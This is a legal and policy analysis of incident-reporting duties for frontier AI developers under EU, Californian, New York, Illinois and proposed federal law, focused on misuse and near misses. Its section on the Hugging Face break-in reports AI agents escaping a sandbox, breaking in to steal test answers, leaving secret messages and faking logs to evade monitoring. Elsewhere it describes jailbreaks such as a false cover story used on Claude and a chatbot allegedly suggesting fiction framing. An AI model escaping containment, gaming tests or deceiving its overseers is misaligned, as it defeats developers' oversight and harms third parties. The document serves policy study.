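All three state laws allow federal rules to replace their own incident reporting. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets requirements at least roughly as strict, the state agency can designate it. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated rules then satisfies the state duty to the extent that it follows them. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits. A company that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard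 would also violate the state law.

### Penalties for failing to report

| | Maximum penalty | Who can be penalised | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission |
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
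| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |

The EU figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers intentional and negligent breaches. It also allows fines for wrong or incomplete answers to the Commission's requests for information. A provider that hid an incident could therefore be fined again if it also concealed the incident when the AI Office asked about it. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments the provider made under the Code.

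For a company with a turnover of €500 million, 3% is €15 million. A company with €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The states' maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", and a smaller share of a richer company's revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported the California bill's $1 million limit. Industry groups nevertheless opposed the bill as a burden on developers.

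Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the states' penalty clauses apply only to large developers. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reproduces New York's clause, and the other two clauses have the same limit. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would break the law by hiding the chemical attack, but it would owe no civil penalty under these clauses. California's attorney general might still try to treat the failure to report as an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

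The states' maximum penalty also doesn't grow with delay. New York and Illinois charge large developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file an ownership disclosure statement, but neither sets a daily penalty for a late incident report. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a judge could penalise a report that was a year late more heavily than one a day late, but only up to the same maximum. Victims cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act for a missed report, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations.

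A $1 million penalty is unlikely to be a large company's main reason to report. The company's lawyers may worry more that a lawsuit or an employee will reveal a failure to report, and that a jury will treat it as evidence of concealment. The EU's fines are large enough to affect the decision directly.

### Reports and enforcement so far

The European Commission has confirmed one report, from OpenAI, about its agents' use of the German wiki. That case involved no customer misuse, so it provides little evidence of how companies apply the deadlines when a user commits a crime. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because each deadline depends on what a company knew and when, and those facts are usually in its own records.

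Cal OES gives no running total of reports on the page that links to its portal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI missed a report, so the case does not test the deadlines.

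## When misuse that need not be reported still obliges a company to reassess

Misuse that a company need not report can still oblige it to reassess its models' risks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have promised to do so when they find evidence that a model is more dangerous, or a safeguard weaker, than they thought. Under California and New York law, misuse obliges a large developer to reassess only if its own framework requires it.

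### What signatories must monitor

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's text of the Code commits signatories to "post-market monitoring" from a model's release until its retirement. They must gather information that could show a systemic risk is no longer acceptable. If a signatory runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model inside those products too.

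The Code lists eleven example methods. The most relevant one for misuse is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any incidents that follow. A company's record of banned accounts would supply most of this information. Other methods include privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searching known malware, public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use the model. Signatories must "take into account" these methods, so they need not use them all.

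Signatories must normally also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company may therefore learn of a weakness from an evaluator before a criminal finds it.

### When the findings require a reassessment

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory can respond to what it finds by looking more closely at one risk or by repeating its full risk assessment. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Measure 4.2 also commits the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. A reassessment can therefore have much greater consequences for a company than an incident report, which only gives the authorities information.

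A signatory must carry out the full assessment before releasing a model and whenever it has grounds to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. A separate test applies to its framework, which sets the risk thresholds and procedures for all its models.

| | Serious incident report | Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) |
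|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined" | Reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined" |
| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | An example of such grounds | An example, if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are not acceptable |
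| Models that count | The signatory's own | The model itself or a similar one | The signatory's own or similar ones |
| Time allowed | 2 to 15 days for the initial report | "A reasonable amount of time", and normally at least every six months for the most capable models | At least every 12 months, with any update "without undue delay" afterwards |

Neither reassessment test requires harm, but "materially undermined" excludes a lot of misuse. Suppose a company justified a release with tests in which its classifiers stopped 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. If it then bans a user whose requests the classifiers stopped, its justification is unaffected. If it finds a user whose jailbreak worked every time for a week, the 99% figure no longer describes the model's real resistance, and the company would have to reassess even if the user never bought any chemicals.

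Signatories define part of the test themselves, because each Model Report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. Measure 7.6's first example of grounds for an update is that one of those conditions has occurred. A company that describes the conditions vaguely must still meet the general test, but a missed update becomes harder to prove.

### How serious a near miss must be

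Under Measure 1.3, a near miss is a reason to assess the framework if it is "likely to indicate" that the risks from at least one model are not acceptable. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses that "have occurred", without that qualification.

Read literally, Measure 7.6 would require a full assessment after every near miss, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might produce near misses every day. The list is better read as examples of events that can undermine a justification, so a near miss that leaves the justification intact requires no update. The Code's recital on proportionality supports this reading, since under it signatories are not expected to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

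The difference in wording probably still matters. The drafters qualified one measure but not the other, and reassessing one model is a smaller task than reassessing a framework. A cautious signatory would therefore revisit a Model Report on weaker evidence than it would need to revisit its framework.

Both measures also cover similar models, meaning models that a signatory assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities. One company's threat report can therefore give its competitors grounds to reassess.

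### What the AI Office learns from a reassessment

When a signatory confirms an updated Model Report, it must normally give the AI Office access within five business days. The update includes a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, so the AI Office could learn of misuse that nobody had to report as an incident.

This is a less reliable source of information than incident reporting. If a company decides that its justification still holds, it doesn't have to explain why until its next six-monthly update. It can skip that update too if, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is due within a month. The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, so the AI Office could ask why a company dismissed a near miss, but only if it knew the near miss had happened.

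Article 55 of the AI Act does not list triggers or set a timetable for reassessment, so providers outside the Code can more easily argue that misuse did not call for a new assessment.

### The states leave the trigger to the company

Section 22757.12 of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. One is updating the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a company could have no criteria beyond the annual review. Another is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but most detected misuse falls well short of those. The section does not mention near misses.

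A framework must also explain how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but only for decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 itself does not require another such review after release, whatever the company learns about its users. The annual review covers the framework, not each model's risks, so a company could comply by rereading the framework and finding nothing to change.

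SB 53 requires more of a large developer that has made promises in its own framework. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident. If it has promised a new risk assessment whenever a user gets past its weapons safeguards, skipping one is a violation, even though the law didn't require the promise.

The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives companies a reason to re-examine their evidence. Suppose a developer claimed publicly that its safeguards reliably prevent help with biological weapons, and later found users who had received it. SB 53 protects the original claim if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Repeating the claim after the discovery would be much harder to defend.

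New York's framework duty has the same content as California's. Neither state requires a company to send its agency a copy of a reassessment prompted by customers' misuse, but a company that materially changes its framework must publish the change.

#### An early dispute over a broken promise

In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following its own framework. The alleged violations concern OpenAI's failure to publish an assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. The framework sorts risks into tiers, but OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It did assess both models under its older Preparedness Framework. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, says of SB 53, "It's totally up to them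 to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It has a defence because its framework commits it to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A case about neglected misuse evidence would also depend on how firmly the company had committed itself, though this dispute is not about misuse. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker commitments, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

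### What the companies' frameworks say about misuse

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. It treats its test results as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in "real world use and misuse", so evidence from attackers can raise its estimate of what a model can do. The company uses threat intelligence, classifiers and investigations to decide whether a model needs more safeguards.

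OpenAI's commitments on updates are narrower. It will update a Model Report if the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, but only for models subject to the AI Act. Its examples include "a serious incident" but not near misses. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. As a signatory, it is still bound by the Code's wording on near misses, but in California the omission leaves the attorney general with less to enforce.

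Google is more explicit about failed attempts. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards could consider what data suggest about the likelihood of attempted misuse. Google would need stronger safeguards if attempts were frequent and could justify weaker ones if they were rare. This process applies only to models that have reached one of Google's capability levels for dangerous uses. After release, Google "may" update its assessments and safeguards in response to monitoring, including information about incidents.

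Google DeepMind's earlier *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* was firmer, specifying that Google should periodically review its safeguards using information such as "related misuse or misuse attempt incidents". The current edition still firmly commits Google to reviewing the framework itself at least once a year, and sooner if Google has reasonable grounds to believe that it has been materially undermined. That wording closely follows Measure 1.3.

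Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one of the documents in which the company covers this subject, is voluntary and uses its own, more extreme idea of catastrophic risk, which includes existential threats. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include threat intelligence "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It will publish updates to those protections in its Risk Reports, which it uses to evaluate its models' capabilities and safeguards together.

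The policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance documents. Anthropic says its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers how the company grades its models' capabilities, reduces their risks and responds to safety incidents. Breaking a commitment in the voluntary policy would not in itself violate SB 53, unless the compliance framework contained the same commitment.

### A documented change after detected misuse

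Anthropic's response to GTG-2002, a 2025 data extortion campaign, is the clearest public example of misuse leading a company to change its safeguards. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier to detect similar activity, but it did not announce a new risk assessment or a lower threshold for concern. No reporting duty prompted the change, since SB 53 was not yet in force and the AI Act's deadline for existing models had not passed.

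OpenAI's promises after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, such as periodic checks on its detection thresholds, are a weaker example. OpenAI made them after eight people had died, and the thresholds determine which conversations a reviewer sees, not how much risk the company will accept.

Companies probably make many similar changes without announcing them. OpenAI (2025) says that the teams that monitor its users and enforce its policies pass what they learn to its safety researchers, and Google (2026) says it uses monitoring after launch to improve its models. Publishing the details of a new classifier could help attackers avoid it, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence that companies ignore misuse. However, the shortage leaves outsiders relying on the companies' own accounts.

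### The three cases under the reassessment rules

The three results below assume that the Code and SB 53 covered the models involved. They also depend partly on justifications that the companies have not published in full.

#### The blocked weapons request

Anthropic's classifier worked when it blocked the chikungunya grant application, so the block alone would hardly undermine a justification that relied on the classifier. The events that followed are a better reason to reassess. The platform's operator returned within days of the ban, and in another case a researcher moved to weaker models with fewer safeguards. If Anthropic had assumed that bans keep determined users out, it would have to revisit that assumption. It could still conclude that the risks were acceptable, because Claude's help was modest in both cases.

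The company whose model the platform used as a fallback may have had more to reassess than Anthropic, because its model could have answered the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic's warning to the affected companies would have given that company the information it needed to start reassessing.

#### The espionage campaign

Cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code's description of cyber offence includes helping attackers work on a larger scale, which Claude did for GTG-1002 after the operators tricked it into cooperating.

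A signatory in Anthropic's position would have strong grounds to update its Model Report, even if it concluded that none of the successful intrusions was a serious incident. The roughly 26 failed attacks would also support an update, because they show how much of the work the model did and how long the operators evaded its refusals. Other signatories with similarly capable models would have to consider whether the same false story would work on theirs.

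Under SB 53, the result would depend on the company's framework. OpenAI's second cyber tier, for instance, includes models that automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. If GTG-1002 had used an OpenAI model, OpenAI could have cited the human approvals as evidence that the attacks were not fully automated, but it would have needed to examine the campaign to make that argument.

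#### The account ban

OpenAI's ban of Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 would probably not have required a reassessment under the Code. Even if her messages amounted to a near miss, a Model Report justifies accepting only systemic risks, which must be specific to the most capable models and significant for the EU as a whole. One person planning an attack with ordinary guns is neither a systemic risk under the Code nor a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

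The second account could be different. If ChatGPT did advise her to present her requests as fiction to get round its safeguards, as *Mother Jones* alleges, the same advice might work for someone seeking a nerve agent. A signatory that found such a conversation would have to check whether its weapons safeguards had the same weakness.

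## The Hugging Face break-in and proposals to make near misses reportable

Much of the debate about wider reporting stems from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked them to, so the incident involved no misuse. California officials said that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI and members of Congress have since proposed changes that would cover a repeat of the break-in, but most would not cover a customer who used a model to do the same thing.

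### What happened

OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' ability to hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to look for them. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

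The known harm was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

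### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In a statement published in September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The categories that require harm are easy to rule out, at least on the narrow reading of "materialization". Nobody was hurt, which excludes weight theft and loss of control, and the losses were nowhere near $1 billion. Snow's word "threshold" suggests that Cal OES was looking at the size of the harm, which would fit the narrow reading. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also assumes that reading, since it describes the category as requiring harm above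 the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Neither view binds a court. On the wide reading, the break-in was a cyberattack without human direction that did some harm, so a dispute would be about whether it was part of a risk of much larger losses.

#### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Neither of the Cal OES remarks deals with the deception category, which requires no harm but does require a materially greater catastrophic risk.

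In July, Arnold and Llerena were undecided about whether the models had deceived anyone. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and there was no public evidence yet that they had hidden what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. If they faked the logs to keep OpenAI from noticing, they used deception to subvert its monitoring.

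KQED gives a simpler explanation, that the law did not apply because SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

They consider the link to catastrophic risk the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise that risk a little, and a break-in to get test answers is far removed from mass casualties or $1 billion in losses. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The company had a reasonable case for not reporting, but the question is closer than Snow's remark suggests.

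The 15-day deadline may pass before a developer knows whether an incident belongs in this category. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, its deadline passed by 5 August, about three weeks before METR published its findings. OpenAI may have known about the faked logs earlier, but a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether its model was deceptive and what that implies. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, because the report is supposed to produce it.

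Cal OES might not have learned much from a report anyway, because the state's short form requires less information than OpenAI had already published. According to Mission Local, even METR's investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been.

### The same break-in with a human attacker

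KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion deliberately. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. The intrusion would still not be reportable under SB 53.

If a customer told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face and copy the same five datasets, the harm would be identical, so the categories that require death, injury or enormous losses still would not apply on the narrow reading. The deception category would also be harder to satisfy, because if the customer lied about being a security tester, he, rather than the model, would be deceiving the company. The category would apply only if the model also deceived its developer, for instance by falsifying its logs on his instruction,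 and only if this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

The wide reading doesn't help much either, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a human supervises, and a customer who approves each step is supervising the attack. A company therefore has a weaker reason to report a crime its customer commits deliberately than one its model commits unprompted.

This difference matters most when the victim cannot tell that a model was involved. Hugging Face recognised an automated attacker and announced the break-in, so OpenAI could connect it with its own test. A small firm whose customer records are stolen may never learn that the thief used a chatbot, even though the chatbot's developer may have all the thief's instructions in its logs. If the developer bans the account and tells nobody, the state has no way to connect the account to the theft.

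### What the EU test would give

The Hugging Face break-in did not obviously cause any of the four harms in Article 3(49). The datasets appear to have contained test material rather than personal information, so even the category covering breaches of fundamental rights fits poorly. A provider that had not signed the Code of Practice could argue that it had nothing to report.

OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and it is hard to call hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems a minor breach. Its best counterargument would be that the AI Act's duties concern models on the EU market, while OpenAI says most of the activity came from an internal research model that it had not released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

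The Commission has publicly confirmed only one formal report from OpenAI, and it concerned the German wiki, not Hugging Face.

If a customer had directed the attack, the Code would still require a report. But the Commission's guidelines on the Act fit an escape from OpenAI's own test environment much better than a customer's attack on someone else's servers.

### Calls to change California's law

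In an August 2026 post, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that neither the Hugging Face break-in nor similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had triggered the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post, in which OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

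The word "could" means the proposal would cover near misses. But it would expressly require companies only to monitor for incidents, not to report them, so lawmakers would also have to widen the definition of a reportable incident. It would also cover only models in training or evaluation. GTG-1002 and GTG-2002, the two hacking campaigns Anthropic disclosed in 2025, used products that customers could already buy, so a law limited to this proposal would not have affected either case.

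Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law, although he did not think the work was finished. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Because it never took effect, no agency or court has interpreted it.

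Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Both remarks could be true even if every company were complying. If the definition excludes nearly everything that happens, an agency that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies are obeying the law or hiding incidents.

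#### The attorney general's lawsuit

State officials have had to get information in other ways. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

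The complaint alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and "misled the public about it". The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

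The complaint's most relevant allegation for incident reporting is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew about, and the rest came out only because an attorney general was investigating.

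California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the order to change practices would probably matter more. The theory that OpenAI misled the public might also apply to misuse if a developer claimed its safeguards were working while it banned users who had defeated them.

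### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The definition of a critical safety incident in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four categories as the state laws, but it removes the requirement of death or bodily injury from two of them:

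- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, is reportable even if nobody is hurt.
- So is "loss of control" of a frontier model, a phrase the bill does not define.
- Deception of the developer remains reportable without harm if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, as in the state laws.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is unchanged.

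A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The agents' escape at OpenAI would very likely qualify as a loss of control, a category with no exception for evaluations.

#### What the bill would do about misuse

Customer misuse still falls mainly under the category that requires harm, and that category uses the same ambiguous word, "materialization". The sponsors' explanation, a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), rephrases the category as "harm from a materialized catastrophic risk", which fits either reading.

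The federal bill changes the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways that would affect misuse. It adds cyber weapons to the states' list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covers any help with these weapons that "is not publicly available" instead of requiring expert-level help. An attack by a hacker who supervises every step might therefore be covered by the weapons item if the model wrote new malware for him. He would still have to cause harm, and the risk would still have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. GTG-1002's intrusions would probably remain unreported, particularly since critics described the group's techniques as off-the-shelf.

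A jailbreak would be reportable without any harm if it counted as a loss of control. The bill does not support that reading, because it lists "evading control of such developer or a user" as something a model does, and a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants. If a court accepted that reading, companies would have to report every successful jailbreak of a frontier model within 72 hours, including trivial ones such as getting a chatbot to swear.

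The bill's 24-hour duty to warn the police has the same gap as the states' laws, so it would not have required a warning about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025.

#### Its prospects

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to introduce a new version.

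Trahan's office said the original bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the reworked bill would override only state laws that are less strict, so a state could still require companies to report misuse that harmed nobody.

### The case for reporting near misses

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law that requires reports only of massive damage or loss of life would give the government little information that it and the public did not already have. That is a little too strong, because after a chemical attack the police might not know that the attacker had used a chatbot. But a report on an attack with 60 victims comes too late to help them. A report that someone had obtained instructions for such an attack but not used them could prompt a company or government to act before anyone was hurt.

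Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine nine US industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which they say is consistent with safety research. They also distinguish near misses from earlier stages. Applied to misuse, a weak classifier is a hazard. It becomes a "situation" once the company releases the model to the public, because people can then exploit the weakness. If a user gets past the classifier and obtains a working procedure for a toxin but poisons nobody, that is a near miss. A poisoning is a harm event, the only one of these stages that the state laws cover for misuse.

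Their examples include fraud and help with planning explosives attacks, so they clearly have misuse in mind. Their article is a guide to design choices, not a proposal for a particular statute, and they acknowledge that their definition may not work as a legal test.

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, starts from SB 53's purpose of generating evidence for later policy while the technology is changing quickly. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government, and they treat how to sort incident reports as an important early choice. Their summary does not propose a new reporting trigger or mention near misses. The conclusion may still influence state officials, because one member of the writing group now works at Cal OES. Two other contributors have since joined Anthropic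 and OpenAI.

Wider reporting is also not a novel idea in American law, since New York enacted and then repealed a trigger based on increased risk.

### The objections, and the replies

#### Too many trivial reports

Suppose a company blocks 2,000 weapons-related requests a day and the law makes each one reportable. The agency would receive 730,000 reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take roughly 100 full-time analysts. Most of the reports would be about students and curious people, and the few serious ones would be hard to find.

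Arnold and Llerena reply that the reporting burden should depend on how serious the event is. Serious incidents need quick individual reports, while other events could go into periodic ones. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first. In the example, the company could report the 730,000 blocked requests as a single figure each quarter and write individual reports only when its safeguards failed.

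Aviation shows that a reporting system can handle many minor events. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that pilots, airport staff and others report 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. But a bird strike is easier to recognise than a near miss involving a chatbot. Someone has to decide whether a user who asked about toxins was a dangerous person, a student or a novelist, and Anthropic says it often can't tell.

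#### Vague triggers

A company that faces penalties for misjudging a vague definition may report everything or argue that nothing qualifies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an engineer who opened a file of model weights without the right permission would seem to trigger a federal report, even if he closed it at once. The act's term "loss of control" could mean a mass escape like OpenAI's, or an agent that deletes one file it was told to keep.

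Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about existing law, since terms such as "deception" are hard to prove. They suggest basing the reporting duty on whether an event reveals information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or that demonstrates a failure of safety or security. These criteria are more useful than a bare reference to near misses, but a developer could avoid the "unexpected" criterion by claiming to have foreseen almost anything.

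They therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to make and revise rules. New York's office has such a power, but California's power does not cover the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section covers subjects such as safety frameworks, auditors and report formats, but it does not direct the new official in charge to define loss of control.

#### Confidentiality

A useful report on a jailbreak explains how the user got past the safeguards. An agency that collected hundreds of these reports would hold instructions for attacking AI models, which spies and criminals would want to steal. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, and the reports would describe users who harmed nobody.

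State public records laws already exempt incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to see them. Reports on near misses could also leave out users' names, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could anonymise and aggregate the reports. Doing both works better for counts of near misses than for jailbreak reports, because the most useful part of a jailbreak report is the method.

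Secrecy also has a drawback, because information is of little use, as Arnold and Llerena point out, if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want officials to share it with companies that face the same danger and with other governments, for which Article 78(5) of the AI Act provides a route. A warning that other developers could act on would reduce the risk of another successful jailbreak, but every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

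#### Less reason to look

The strongest objection to a wider duty to report misuse may be that it would discourage companies from looking for it. A company that never looks may already avoid the state deadlines, and making near misses reportable would increase its advantage over a careful competitor. Companies might respond by cutting their threat-intelligence teams, keeping logs for a shorter time or agreeing with more customers not to store their data.

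Penalties also affect whether companies look for and report incidents. Wei and Heim write that a voluntary system for learning from incidents will fail if the people who should report fear fines. Because systems designed both to teach and to punish are rare, they suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million per day of violation, so a company that reported 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million. That gives companies a strong reason to report the incidents they find, but also another reason to avoid looking for them.

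A minimum duty to look would weaken this incentive. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies will skip risk assessments or do them badly if the law attaches duties to the results without requiring the assessments. OpenAI's monitoring proposal would address this for models in development, but it would need to cover customers' use as well. In the EU, signatories to the Code have already promised to monitor models after release, and near misses can trigger reassessments that partly substitute for reports.

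### Whether the proposals would cover misuse

The table applies each approach to two kinds of misuse and to an unprompted break-in like OpenAI's. In the weapons case, the user gets past a safeguard and receives expert instructions that are not publicly available. In both break-ins, the harm is as limited as it was at Hugging Face.

| | A user obtains weapons instructions but harms nobody | A customer directs a break-in | A model breaks in unprompted |
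|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | No report | No report | No report, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception |
| EU Code of Practice | No report, but possibly a reassessment | Report if the breach is serious | Report if the breach is serious |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Not covered | Not covered | Monitoring required during training and evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | No report | No report, except perhaps on the wide reading | Report likely, as loss of control |
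| Arnold and Llerena's criteria | Report likely | Report if it reveals a new capability or a failed safeguard | Report likely |
| Wei and Heim's definition | Near miss | Harm event | Harm event |

The two legislative proposals, from OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, would mainly address models that act on their own, because such a model caused the alarm. The researchers' broader criteria would also cover misuse, but nobody has yet turned them into a bill.

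A reporting trigger for misuse could be fairly narrow. It might require a report when a user gets past a safeguard and receives help that would count towards a catastrophic risk if an attack followed. Under that rule, a company would have to report the case of the man who made a toxic gas with a model's help, even if police arrested him before he released it. It would not have to report the chikungunya grant application, because Anthropic's classifier blocked it. Some of the step-by-step poison guides that ChatGPT reportedly gave users might qualify, depending on whether the same instructions were publicly available and whether the poison could have hurt more than 50 people.

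The company would still have to judge whether the help was expert-level, as it does now after an attack. A reporting trigger tied to catastrophic risk would also exclude most hacking, fraud and shootings, as well as the conversations that led OpenAI to ban Van Rootselaar.
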